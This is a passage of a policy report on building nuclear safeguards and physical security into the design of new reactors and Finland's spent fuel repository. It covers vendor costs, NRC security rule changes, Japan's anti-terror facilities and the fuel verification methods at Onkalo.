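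Inspectors would also want a reliable record of the reactor's power, because the energy it has produced shows roughly how much uranium it has used and how much plutonium it has made. A microreactor may supply heat as well as electricity to a factory or a town, and the calculation will be wrong if nobody measures the heat. Moving a reactor to a new site halfway through its life makes the record harder to follow.

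### Westinghouse's four effects

A vendor could deal with some of this on the drawing board, by providing places for seals, power meters and sensor cables. Westinghouse began considering safeguards early in the eVinci programme, and three of its specialists described the work in 2023, in *Implementing Safeguards by Design for an Advanced Reactor* (Wood, Bredenkamp and Grice). According to Mayhew, they identified four ways in which safeguards can affect the business case for a reactor:

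- Direct cost: the plant becomes more expensive to build and run.
- Design effort and delay: extra requirements take engineers' time and may hold up the project.
- Uncertainty: it is harder to predict what the approved design will cost and when it can go on sale.
- Wider markets: the vendor can sell to countries that require international safeguards.

The first three count against safeguards and the fourth in favour. Mayhew reports that, as of 2023, Westinghouse had found a net positive effect for eVinci, but gives no figures. Bredenkamp and colleagues explain the reasoning in general terms. They expect more risk and higher design costs in the short term, in return for fewer surprises later and access to more customers. Early reviews had already found technical problems that would otherwise have forced fundamental redesigns.

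An invented example shows how the vendor can gain overall. Suppose safeguards add $20 million to the design cost and $0.2 million to the cost of each reactor. Without safeguards, the vendor would earn $2 million per reactor, and it expects to sell 50 at home. Because it builds every reactor to the same design, it earns $10 million less on home sales and must recover $30 million in total from exports. Each export earns $1.8 million, so the vendor makes a net gain after 17 exports.

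This way of counting has a weakness, because a reactor sold to a country with a comprehensive agreement has to accept safeguards whether or not the vendor planned for them. The export income is therefore mostly a benefit of accepting safeguards, and it counts as a benefit of early design only if a late start would have lost the sales. Otherwise, early design is worth what the vendor saves by not having to redesign the reactor later. Westinghouse says it avoided redesigns, which is some evidence of such savings, but it has not published a figure for them.

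Westinghouse also has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to sell eVinci, and it presented safeguards to its own executives as a competitive advantage. It was risking its own money, which is a reason to take its view seriously. But Los Alamos National Laboratory trained its engineers, and the US government's ARISE programme helped them work out which measures the IAEA would probably use. A start-up without such public help might get a different result.

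Staff working on another Westinghouse reactor, the AP300, a small pressurised water reactor with conventional fuel, sounded less confident a year later. Bredenkamp, Caretti and colleagues, in *Reactor Designer Lessons learned on the Approach to Safeguards by Design*, suggest that uncertainty about cost may be the greatest risk in the effort, because they cannot identify all the costs in advance.

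### What the cost figures measure

The general case for early design relies heavily on a systems-engineering estimate, cited by Bjornard and colleagues, that the concept phase accounts for about 8% of a system's life-cycle cost but commits 70–80% of it. For a plant with a lifetime cost of $1 billion, the designers would have spent about $80 million by the end of that phase and largely determined how the owner will spend $700–800 million. The choice of a sealed core, for example, saves the owner a refuelling machine and a spent fuel pool, but it also means that no inspector will see the fuel for eight years.

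The estimate does not mean that early attention to safeguards saves 70% of anything. Most of the committed money pays for fuel, steel and staff that the plant needs anyway. The figure supports the claim that early choices matter, but only safeguards projects can show how much a late change costs. The available numbers differ a lot in this respect:

| Figure | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8% spent, 70–80% committed | Engineering systems in general | Rule of thumb |
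| Cost of corrections rises by orders of magnitude | A hypothetical project in the IAEA's reactor guide | Illustration |
| 0.1% of capital cost | Safeguards at a power plant, with early planning | IAEA estimate |
| Several million dollars over five years | New monitoring equipment at Canada's 19 reactors | Projected cost of a real retrofit |
| "Significantly" higher cost, no sum | Authentication added to shared instruments at Rokkasho | Experience at one plant |

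The Canadian project provides the closest available figure to an actual cost. If it cost $5 million, that would be about $260,000 per reactor, a small amount for a large power station. A 5-megawatt microreactor produces less than a hundredth as much electricity as most of those reactors, so the same $260,000 would be a much greater financial burden on its owner.

Mayhew also describes an older case from the 1980s, when the IAEA began to consider wide use of unattended monitoring systems. It judged them worthwhile where they would pay for themselves within three years by reducing inspectors' work. Former agency officials later said that installing the systems was costly and time-consuming, and that the compromises involved made safeguards less effective. Mayhew gives no cost figures, but the loss of effectiveness may matter more, since money alone may not fix a poor camera position.

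The three-year test would be hard to pass at a microreactor. A $300,000 system would have to save $100,000 a year. That is plausible where inspectors work every day but doubtful at a site they visit once a year, unless getting there is very expensive.

### Why vendors hold back

Even when designing for safeguards early saves money overall, the vendor may get little of the saving. Fewer inspections mean less work for the IAEA, the operator and the host state, but the vendor pays the engineers. Whitlock and colleagues report that designers worry about spending money before they have a customer, on safeguards that are legally the operator's responsibility and may change. The IAEA replies that easier inspection makes for a better product, which is true if buyers notice the difference and will pay for it.

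Many developers are also small companies with no safeguards specialist. Even Westinghouse has limited experience. Its AP300 is based on the larger AP1000, but all the AP1000s it has built are in the United States and China, and none has a full set of IAEA safeguards. Developers worry about trade secrets too, so the IAEA offers to keep design data on an isolated internal network, restrict who attends meetings and, if necessary, destroy the data afterwards.

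The AP300 team's main complaint is that it lacks definite requirements to design to. It wants to know how bright the lights must be for the IAEA's cameras, how much backup power the equipment needs and for how long, and where everything will go. The IAEA's reactor guide advises designers to provide cables and wall openings even without detailed criteria. Bredenkamp and colleagues respond that they cannot plan the space accurately without this information.

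A large plant can use a spare room for safeguards equipment whose requirements were unknown at the design stage, but a plant in four containers has no spare room. The IAEA, however, cannot promise a vendor the final safeguards approach before the customer is known. It could perhaps publish the size, power needs and lighting requirements of its usual equipment, since Whitlock and colleagues say the types of measures do not vary much between states.

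Some vendors approach the IAEA hoping for a "stamp of approval" that would help them sell their reactors, but the agency cannot give one.

### Everyone waits for someone else

Mayhew calls the result a catch-22. The IAEA cannot compel vendors to plan for safeguards and is reluctant to court individual companies, so it looks to governments and industry. Governments, also worried about favouritism, leave the matter to industry. Companies, if they think about safeguards at all, look to the IAEA. Mayhew believes most advanced reactor developers either do not know the requirements or are not considering them.

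A determined company can get around this circular problem. Westinghouse has sought an agreement to send early eVinci design information directly to the IAEA, and other companies can use the agency's 2018 programme for small reactors, but both options depend on companies volunteering.

Mayhew contrasts this with safety. Between 2005 and 2008 the US Department of Energy reviewed how its projects integrated safety into design, and then adopted new standards. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later concluded that senior managers had been too committed to let the effort fail, and that safeguards by design lacked comparable backing.

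### Who could break the circle

**Licensing rules** could put some pressure on vendors to design for safeguards. When Mayhew wrote in 2024, no state was on record as requiring safeguards by design for a licence. For a sealed reactor, the supplier's regulator could, for example, require places for IAEA seals and a pause for inspection before workers close the core. A regulator in a nuclear-weapon state has little domestic reason to do so. However, the American and Canadian regulators are reviewing eVinci together, which at least gives the future host's regulator a say while the design can still change.

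**Buyers' specifications** give the vendor a commercial reason to act. A buyer could refuse to pay for a core that the IAEA had not verified. But it could not open the factory to inspectors, and one small customer might lose its place in the vendor's order queue. Several buyers with the same specification would have more influence. According to World Nuclear News' *Trilateral cooperation agreement on SMR deployment* (2026), the United States, Japan and South Korea plan to support a standard fleet of small reactors in the Indo-Pacific, with simplified contracts. Those contracts could include a common safeguards clause.

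**Public funding** could pay for instruments and expertise that no single vendor would buy, though a vendor could still decline the help. The same agreement came with more than $10 million for FIRST, an American programme that helps countries prepare for small reactors. Mayhew had suggested that FIRST could support the work of the IAEA and non-governmental organisations. (Mayhew works for one, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.) But the new money is for project development and training, and the announcement doesn't reserve any of it for safeguards.

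**Export conditions** suit the sealed core best. The government that licenses the export can also offer the factory to the IAEA for inspection, so it could refuse to let a reactor leave until inspectors had verified and sealed the core. Mayhew found no government that made safeguards by design a condition of export. If one government did so alone, its vendors might lose sales to less demanding competitors, so the main supplier states would probably have to agree on the rule.

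The IAEA would still need inspectors to send, and its regular budget has barely grown in real terms since the 1980s. But if the factory made 50 cores a year, a small team could verify all of them in one building before they left for 50 hard-to-reach sites.

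## The design basis threat and the layout of new reactors

A remote microreactor is hard to inspect and expensive to guard. American rules require at least ten armed responders at a nuclear power plant at all times. Suppose, with invented figures, that filling each of those ten posts around the clock takes five people, and that each person costs the owner $120,000 a year. The responders would then cost $6 million a year, or about $0.76 per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90% of the time. For a 5-megawatt reactor that runs just as much, they would cost about $152 per megawatt-hour, several times the usual wholesale price of American electricity.

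Developers of small reactors would therefore like to rely more on the building and the physics of the reactor to protect the plant. How far they can do so depends on which attackers the plant has to keep out.

### Who writes the threat, and who may read it

The design basis threat describes the attackers an operator must be able to defeat, including their numbers, skills and equipment, and the help an insider might give them. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, leave each state to define its own. Typically the regulator does this with the intelligence services and the police. They assess who might attack, then decide which of those attackers to include. The state has to deal with anything stronger, so this decision also determines how much of the cost of defence falls on a power company.

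Governments keep the details of the design basis threat secret because anyone who knew them could work out what would overwhelm the guards. The United States publishes a general outline in its regulations and restricts the rest as "safeguards information", a term unrelated to IAEA safeguards. Companies may process this information only on stand-alone computers, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges significantly burdens vendors trying to design security in from the start. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would let vendors view the information over a protected network.

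An American vendor with the right permissions can design against a design basis threat written by its own regulator. But an exporter may not have a customer yet, and a future customer's government may not want to share its design basis threat with a foreign company. Sharing this information with vendors was one of the issues raised in a survey at a 2023 IAEA meeting on small reactors, which Gariazzo summarises.

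In the meantime, a vendor can work with its home country's design basis threat, or an assumed one, and record the assumptions so that a buyer's government can check them against its own. The vendor can decide how long the walls and doors should hold and which equipment matters most, but it cannot know how far away the police will be. Gariazzo divides the work accordingly, with the vendor designing the reactor and the facility and the utility designing the security of the actual site.

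### From threat to vital areas

INFCIRC/225 defines a vital area as one containing equipment or material whose sabotage could lead, directly or indirectly, to high radiological consequences. Identifying these areas is mostly logical analysis, and safety engineers have already done much of it because they know which failures a reactor can withstand.

Analysts start with the radioactive release they want to prevent and look for the combinations of equipment an attacker would have to disable to cause it. American regulators call these combinations target sets. The analysts then set aside any target set that the attackers in the design basis threat could not disable. In each remaining set, the plant has to protect at least one piece of equipment, since the attack fails if it survives.

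Suppose a reactor has two cooling systems, in rooms A and B, and either can cool it alone. Both depend on controls in room C. To stop the cooling, an attacker would have to disable both A and B, or C alone, so the plant must protect C and one of the other two rooms. If the designer instead puts separate controls for each cooling system in the same room as that system, C no longer needs protection, and the guards can concentrate on whichever of A and B is easier to defend.

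In a finished plant, that change requires rewiring safety equipment, so the owner may prefer to post more guards at room C for the next 40 years.

Designers base the layout on the list, putting the vital areas inside a larger protected area with its own barrier and controlled entrances, so that an intruder has to pass several layers. INFCIRC/225 recommends considering physical protection, together with safety and nuclear material accounting, as early as possible when choosing the site and designing a new facility.

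### Delay counts only after the alarm

Walls and doors only delay a determined attacker, giving responders time to arrive. The basic rule is that the delay remaining after detection must be longer than the response time.

In an invented plant, an intruder needs 1 minute to cross the fence and the open ground, 4 minutes to pass the outer door, 5 minutes to pass the inner door and 2 minutes to disable the equipment, or 12 minutes in all. A second version of the plant has a much stronger inner barrier, which takes 25 minutes. The time remaining depends on where the first alarm goes off:

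| First alarm at | Time left, ordinary building | Time left, hardened building |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 12 min | 32 min |
| Outer door | 11 min | 31 min |
| Inner door | 7 min | 27 min |
| The equipment itself | 2 min | 2 min |

On-site guards need 8 minutes to confirm the alarm and get into position. In the ordinary building, they arrive in time if the alarm goes off at the fence or the outer door, but not if it goes off at the inner door. The 5 minutes the intruder has already taken by then don't help the guards, because no alarm had gone off.

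Only sensors that give warning early enough should count towards the plant's chance of stopping an attack. If the fence sensor detects 90% of intruders and the outer door sensor 80%, and they fail independently, the chance of a timely alarm is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 98%. In the ordinary building, even a perfect sensor at the inner door would not raise that chance, because its alarm would come too late.

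If the guards are replaced with police who take 30 minutes to arrive, the ordinary building fails in every row. The hardened one succeeds with an alarm at the fence or the outer door, with a minute or two to spare. The police must also be strong enough to stop the attackers when they get there.

### What the building can do

An underground reactor can be approached from fewer sides, and the surrounding earth provides protection that would otherwise require thicker walls. Bjornard and colleagues note that building underground can also improve safety. With fewer entrances, the owner can spend the same money on stronger doors and better sensors at each one. But people inside need a way out in a fire, so safety engineers may insist on an exit that security planners would rather not have.

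A passive cooling system that removes heat by natural circulation has no pumps to disable and may need no electricity, so it can eliminate some target sets. A reactor that heats up slowly also gives the operator time to restore cooling after the police have regained control of the site. Gariazzo lists low power, low pressure and more robust fuel as other features that can reduce the consequences of sabotage.

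These features do not make a reactor invulnerable, and Argonne's tests may yet find weaknesses in passive cooling. Gariazzo also points out that the features do not protect against theft. Thieves may find a small reactor's fuel more attractive than a large one's, since many small designs use more highly enriched uranium.

### The American rules: from ten responders to a dose limit

The NRC wrote its main security rule for power reactors with large water-cooled plants in mind. The rule requires ten armed responders and prescribes details such as lighting levels and clear zones beside the fence. It is meant to prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. That goal fits a molten salt reactor badly because its fuel is already liquid.

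New applicants have had another option since March 2026, when the NRC published Part 53, a licensing framework meant for any reactor technology. It includes graded security requirements, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The June proposal would open the Part 53 security rule to applicants who use the older licensing routes. It would also rewrite the main rule around consequences, requiring a plant to prevent any release of radioactive material, from any source, large enough to exceed the NRC's reference doses. For an older-style licence, the reference dose is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) to a person at the edge of the site over any two hours.

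An owner who chose this approach would look for "achievable" target sets. These are combinations that the attackers in the design basis threat could disable, that would lead irreversibly to a release above the limit, and that the operator could not put right in time once the attackers had gone. The result of the analysis would determine how much security the plant needs:

| Result of the analysis | What the main security rule would require |
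|---|---|
| No achievable target set, even without guards, alarms or operator action | Exemption from the rest of the rule |
| No achievable target set, provided that guards, alarms or operators do their part | The parts of the rule that keep those measures working |
| At least one achievable target set | The full rule |

A plant in the top row would still have to meet applicable rules on cyberattack, background checks, secret information and theft.

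Even plants subject to the full rule would no longer need a minimum of ten responders. Each owner would work out how many it needs, and could rely partly or entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the plant. Relying on them entirely would require the Commission's advance approval. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements or adopt the new options.

These changes were still pending in the autumn of 2026. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for rewriting the NRC's rules, and in March 2026 officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In July the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gave the public more time to comment on the security proposal. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's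 *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final rule, with a separate rule for microreactors two weeks later. A vendor finishing a design before then has to decide whether to leave room for a guard force that the final rule may not require.

### Fewer guards, or none

For about a decade, the industry has argued for a consequence-based rule, under which security would match the harm an attack could do. A small core contains less radioactive material than a large one, and if no attack within the design basis threat could cause a serious release, ten armed responders add very little protection for the public. At the prices in the invented example, employing them could also make the reactor impossible to sell. Vendors have more reason to pay for an underground building if the regulator then lets their customers employ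 fewer guards.

The NRC largely agrees. It accepts that existing reactors were designed without accounting for security, and sees no reason to make new designs follow rules that compensate for this. In the NRC's (2026) announcement of the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The agency expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

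Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the proposed rule is meant only to save money. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objects that the rule would tolerate attacks that cause a larger radioactive release than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He also considers local police a poor substitute for trained guards because they have other duties, may arrive late and lack the resources to fight modern terrorists.

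The comparison with Three Mile Island holds up. The NRC estimates that the highest dose at the edge of that site was below 1 millisievert, so the proposed limit is at least 250 times higher. In the NRC's defence, it has long used the same reference dose to judge how well reactor designs cope with accidents. But the NRC states in its regulations that the figure is not meant as an acceptable dose to the public in an emergency. A designer can also argue that a severe accident is very unlikely, but that argument does not cover an attack intended to cause one.

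A regulator can test Lyman's point about the police site by site. If the police need 30 minutes to reach a site and the barriers hold for 32, they should arrive in time, but a traffic jam could make them too late. The remote places where vendors hope to sell microreactors are often far from any police force able to take on armed attackers.

His objections are strongest for existing plants, which have large cores and would also be free to cut their guard forces. They are weaker for a small reactor with no achievable target set. But it would be hard to know that it has none, because the analysis would depend on a secret design basis threat and on reactors with little or no operating history, and outsiders could not check it.

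Regulators can test a plant's security analysis, but they are cutting back on the inspections and drills that do so. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a security inspection programme that uses about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Plants will contribute more to planning the mock attacks that test their own defences, though the NRC will still approve the scenarios. The June proposal would also halve the minimum number of tactical drills to two a year, and each member of a guard shift would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Plants would still hold at least one such exercise a year. Reducing these tests now is questionable, because a rule that relies more on analysis needs good tests of that analysis.

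Lyman's organisation welcomes the part of the proposal that would strengthen protection against theft at sites with high-assay low-enriched uranium, the fuel of many small reactors. The current requirements for this class of material date from 1979. The new ones would require owners to detect a theft promptly and delay anyone trying to remove material in bulk. A reactor that is not subject to most of the sabotage rule could therefore still need strong doors and an armed response because of its fuel.

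### Adding security to finished plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered existing plants to strengthen their defences, and in 2003 it raised the design basis threat. Owners could not move the reactor or the cooling systems, but they could add barriers, sensors and staff, who must be paid every year. Bjornard and colleagues call the upgrades costly but give no figure, so their account is weak evidence of how much planning for security early in the design would have saved.

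After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's regulator required every power reactor to have a separate facility from which staff could keep control of the plant after a terrorist attack, including a deliberate aircraft crash. The facility contains a control room, pumps and other equipment. Operators had to finish it within five years of the approval of the detailed construction plan for the reactor's other safety upgrades. A reactor that missed the deadline had to shut down, as Sendai 1 did in March 2020.

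Twelve reactors now have their facilities, but only one, Ohi 4, met the original deadline, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that cites the Kyodo news agency. On 26 August 2026 the regulator said it would start the five years when a reactor begins operating:

| Reactor | Old deadline | New deadline | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa 2 | December 2026 | December 2029 | 36 months |
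| Shimane 2 | August 2028 | January 2030 | 17 months |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2029 | April 2031 | 19 months |

The change saves Onagawa 2 from shutting down within months. Critics told the regulator that operators should finish the facilities before starting their reactors, and accused it of giving in to the power companies. They have a point, because the new rule allows a reactor to run for five years without a defence that the regulator considers necessary. But eleven of twelve projects are late, so the original five-year deadline was probably unrealistic.

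Reactors whose old deadline had already passed get no extension. Slow work on the facility will delay the start of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). On 26 November its owner, TEPCO, said it would revise the construction schedule for units 6 and 7 after finding uneven concrete in some of the main structures (日本時事新聞, *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり*, 2026).

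At a new plant, the builders could finish the backup control room along with everything else, so nobody would have to choose between running an unprotected reactor and shutting down a working one. A facility this large would still be expensive, and bad concrete could still delay the plant.

### When the threat changes

A reactor may run for 60 years, and nobody can write a design basis threat that will last that long. Most designs in the American fleet, for example, date from before anyone worried about small drones or cyberattacks. Rules can also lag far behind changing threats. In February 2026 the NRC dropped three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and a waste repository, including one it had proposed in December 2007, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

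The public part of the June proposal includes little about drones. It would reword the requirement that plants report suspicious flights so that it covers uncrewed aircraft. Those reports would help with intelligence but would not stop a drone. The secret part of the design basis threat may include more about drones.

American plants must already protect the digital systems that serve safety, security and emergency response from cyberattack. The NRC now proposes to let more new applicants choose a consequence-based version of the rule, and to cut about 19% of the controls in its guidance. Passive cooling helps because it takes no commands that an attacker could fake. But some developers want to run reactors remotely or with no staff on site, which would give a network attacker more targets.

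An owner can retrain guards, re-equip them or hire more to meet a new threat more easily than it can alter a building. A plant designed to rely on few guards therefore needs a larger margin of delay time. If new tools cut the time intruders need to get through the hardened building by 10%, from 32 minutes to just under 29, police who take 30 minutes would arrive too late. On-site guards, who need 8 minutes, would still have ample time.

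The proposed exemption has the same weakness. A target set counts as achievable only if the attackers in the design basis threat could disable it, so a plant could lose its exemption if that threat were made stronger. A designer can prepare for this by leaving space for another barrier, a guard post and more sensor cables. For a microreactor that fits into four shipping containers, that space would have to be on the surrounding land, and the buyer would have to pay for the land years before anyone knew whether it was needed.

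## Finland's spent fuel repository: three sets of requirements in one design

Finland's repository for spent fuel will allow far fewer corrections than a reactor, where the owner can add a fence or a guard post decades after construction. Its operator, Posiva, will seal the fuel in copper canisters, place them in bedrock more than 400 metres down and fill in the tunnels behind them. Inspectors therefore have to collect all the information they need about the fuel beforehand.

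### Licensed but still empty

The facility is on the island of Olkiluoto, which also has three of Finland's five power reactors. An encapsulation plant on the surface will pack the fuel into canisters, and the repository is about 430 metres underground. In August 2026 the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, STUK, concluded that the facility met the legal safety requirements, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The government granted the operating licence on 22 October. Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) describes the licence as the world's first for spent fuel disposal.

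Posiva may bury fuel containing up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters. It plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year and expects to continue until the 2120s, as World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports.

Posiva had not placed any spent fuel in the repository by late November 2026. Workers began drilling the first hole for a canister on 26 August (World Nuclear News, *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo*, 2026). In November Posiva took a transfer cask to the encapsulation plant for the first time, in a test without fuel (World Nuclear News, *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant*, 2026). Another cask test has to follow, and STUK must inspect the facility before operation can begin. Posiva has not announced a start date.

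### Why measurement comes before burial

The repository will hold a great deal of plutonium. In 2017, Sweden's interim store held spent fuel containing 6,500 tonnes of uranium and 61 tonnes of plutonium, according to a Swedish paper in the bulletin of the European safeguards research association, ESARDA (2018). If Finnish fuel has a similar composition, Posiva will bury about 7,600 significant quantities of plutonium, and the average canister will contain 18 kg, or more than two significant quantities.

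The fuel also becomes easier to handle over time. Caesium-137, the main source of gamma rays from old spent fuel, halves every 30 years. After 300 years, only about a thousandth of it will remain, but nearly all the plutonium-239 will still be there.

In the storage pools, inspectors have mostly counted assemblies and looked for the blue Cerenkov glow. That is reasonable as long as they can come back with a better instrument. After the assemblies are welded into a canister, nobody can measure any one of them without cutting the canister open, which destroys it. Once the canister is underground, Finnish law forbids damage to the rock and other barriers that isolate it.

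*Safeguards Verification Concept for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Honkamaa, Moring and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach that STUK, the European Commission and the IAEA agreed on. They will measure every assembly rather than a sample, using the most sensitive method available, because they don't know what information future generations will need. Posiva also benefits, because the measurements confirm that the records are right before it takes ownership of the fuel from the power company.

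### One assembly's journey

The first fuel will come from the two older reactors at Olkiluoto. An assembly from one of them passes through five stages, each with its own requirements:

| Stage | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage pool | Cool and shield the fuel for decades | Keep intruders and unauthorised staff away | Measure every assembly |
| Transfer by road, about 3 km | Use a strong, shielded cask | Stay inside the site fence | Make sure nobody opens the cask |
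| Encapsulation | Handle fuel remotely; weld the lid tight | Control who can reach the fuel | Confirm that the declared assemblies go into the canister |
| Descent to the repository | Avoid damage to the copper | Guard the few entrances | Confirm that it is the same, unopened canister |
| Emplacement | Keep copper, clay and rock intact | Make the canister hard to reach | Check the tunnel before workers fill it |

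(The security column gives general aims, because operators keep the details secret.)

The transfer cask has room for 41 assemblies but will carry 36, enough for three canisters. At the encapsulation plant it docks to a shielded handling cell. A crane lifts out one assembly at a time, weighs it and lowers it into a canister with 12 positions. The canister has a cast iron insert for strength and a copper shell 5 cm thick. Machines bolt the iron lid and weld the copper one before the canister goes down to a vertical hole lined with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and keeps water away. Workers then fill the tunnel with clay and seal it.

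### How to find a missing rod

The main measurement takes place under water in the storage pool, while the assembly hangs from the fuel-handling machine. The measurement takes about 5 minutes and adds about 10 minutes to the loading of each assembly, or six hours for a full cask.

*Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) describes the two instruments. Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET) works somewhat like a hospital scanner. The assembly hangs in the middle of a ring, and two banks of 91 detectors circle it and record its gamma rays from all sides. Software turns the readings into a picture of the cross-section, in which a missing rod appears as a gap. *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (Virta, Backholm and colleagues, 2020) points out that older instruments such as the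 Fork detector reveal only a gross loss of material.

The rods in the middle of a fuel assembly are the hardest to detect, because the uranium around them absorbs most of the gamma rays from caesium-137. Europium-154 emits more energetic rays that escape more easily, but it halves every 8.6 years, leaving about 20% after 20 years and 4% after 40. Finnish fuel will have cooled for 20 to 40 years before burial, so europium will help with only some of it.

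The second instrument, Passive Neutron Albedo Reactivity (PNAR), counts neutrons twice. During the first count, water and plastic around the assembly slow escaping neutrons and reflect some of them back into the fuel, where they cause more fissions. For the second, a cadmium shield slides into place and absorbs most of the returning neutrons. The ratio of the two counts shows whether the assembly still contains fissile material. Most Finnish assemblies have a ratio between 1.03 and 1.05, while an assembly that does not multiply neutrons would in theory have a ratio of 0.97.

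The neutron measurement cannot detect the loss of a single rod, but it should expose an assembly of dummy rods that someone had made radioactive enough to fool the gamma detectors.

STUK and its partners tested these methods on 155 assemblies between 2017 and 2025. At its full rate of 60 canisters a year, Posiva would bury 720 assemblies, so the nine years of tests covered fewer assemblies than it would bury in three months. The tests are good evidence that the instruments can detect missing rods, but weaker evidence that they will work day after day unattended.

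### Three inspectorates, one set of readings

STUK is responsible for safeguards under Finnish law. The European Commission inspects under the Euratom treaty, and the IAEA does so under its agreement with Finland and the other European states. The IAEA and the Commission bought PGET devices from an industrial supplier, while STUK developed the neutron instrument.

All three will use the same measurements but reach their own conclusions, which saves Posiva from presenting each assembly three times. But one faulty or manipulated instrument could mislead all three, so authentication will matter as much as it did at Rokkasho. When Honkamaa and colleagues wrote, the three had not yet settled who would own the instruments.

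STUK has an advantage over the IAEA and the Commission because its safety staff are at the site almost all the time. It also hears from other Finnish authorities about construction permits nearby. The other two lack this presence and have to rely more on technology.

*Preliminary concept for safeguarding spent fuel encapsulation plant in Olkiluoto, Finland* (Rautjärvi, Tiitta and Saarinen, 2002) outlined a safeguards approach 14 years before work on the plant's foundations started. In 2012 the IAEA set up a joint project with the Commission and STUK. *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* (Lam Redondo) presents the project as a case of safeguards by design. In that article, a STUK official says the approach reduces retrofits and saves resources, but gives no figures.

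### When a measurement fails

The inspectorates could have placed the main measurement in the handling cell, just before encapsulation, which would have removed any concern about what happened to the fuel during transport. But the plant has nowhere to put a single assembly outside a cask or a canister, so one inconclusive result could hold up the whole line, and inspectors would feel pressure to accept a doubtful reading.

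They chose the pool instead. A doubtful assembly can presumably stay there while the crew loads another. A planned traffic-light display will show the driver of the fuel-handling machine how to proceed. The inspectorates' specialists will need to examine some of the data themselves, because they cannot fully trust the automatic analysis. They must be satisfied with all 36 assemblies before the crew closes the cask.

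Failures could still be a nuisance. Honkamaa and colleagues want more than 99% of first measurements to succeed. The arithmetic shows why:

| First measurements that succeed | Casks with at least one failure | Failures per year, at 720 assemblies |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 67% | 22 |
| 99% | 30% | 7 |
| 99.9% | 4% | Fewer than 1 |

(The middle column is 1 − *p*^36, where *p* is the success rate, and assumes that failures are independent.)

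After inspectors measure the fuel in the pool, it travels 3 km to the encapsulation plant. If the seals or cameras fail on the way, inspectors will have to measure the fuel again, so the designers put a measuring station under the handling cell. The fuel there is in air, but PNAR relies on surrounding water, so engineers would have to redesign it or use a Fork detector instead. Rimppi and colleagues report that PGET also works well in air, but the study they cite used rods of radioactive cobalt, not spent fuel.

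The designers have therefore dealt fairly well with a failed measurement in the pool. Their solution for a failure during transport is less proven, and once a canister is welded shut, the only remedy is to destroy it.

### An identity for a copper canister

Inspectors also need to be able to identify the canister on its way down to the repository, but a seal or an engraved number on the outside could weaken the copper, which has to resist corrosion for at least 100,000 years.

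Researchers at the European Commission's centre in Ispra proposed a harmless mark, a code cut into the inside of the lid and read through the copper with ultrasound. The weld could also serve as a fingerprint, since no two should be quite alike. In tests that ESARDA published, repeated readings of the same weld mostly agreed well. The researchers could not show that each weld was unique, because their sample lids had different shapes. Lam Redondo describes a similar idea that uses a laser to record the weld's surface.

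### Watching the rock without drilling more holes

After workers fill a tunnel, inspectors can no longer enter it to check the design. They will want to know whether anyone is digging towards the canisters from somewhere else. New boreholes or cables near the fuel might help them detect this, but could also let water in.

Lindgren, af Ekenstam and colleagues, most of whom work for the Swedish and Finnish regulators, prefer to avoid putting safeguards equipment underground (*Safeguards Challenges at the Back-end of the Fuel Cycle*, 2021). The tunnels are damp, heavy machines move through them, and unstable rock could stop technicians from reaching a broken instrument. They suggest treating the bedrock itself as the containment, which would give safeguards the same requirement that safety already has, that the rock stay intact.

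Posiva also has to monitor the rock for safety, and some of the data can reveal digging. In the ESARDA bulletin, Pentti, a consultant, and Okko, of STUK, reviewed the whole monitoring programme and found three useful sources: seismic stations, water pressure in deep boreholes, and aerial photographs with land-use records.

The 18 seismic stations locate blasting accurately enough to show whether it belongs to the licensed construction. They are less reliable for detecting boring machines. Any kind of digging changes the water pressure if it hits a fractured zone that carries groundwater. In 2008 a pilot hole for the access tunnel hit such a zone and leaked for more than two weeks. The water level fell by about 8.5 metres in a borehole 230 metres away, and by 1.6 metres in another a kilometre away.

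The boreholes already existed, and Posiva has divided them with inflatable plugs so that they do not become new channels for water. The data can therefore be used for safeguards without further damage to the rock.

The data come from the operator, so the IAEA may not be able to trust them. ESARDA's paper calls this an obstacle to the agency's use of the data. STUK already receives the seismic results for its own safeguards work, and the IAEA can read the published reports as open information, but neither is independent verification.

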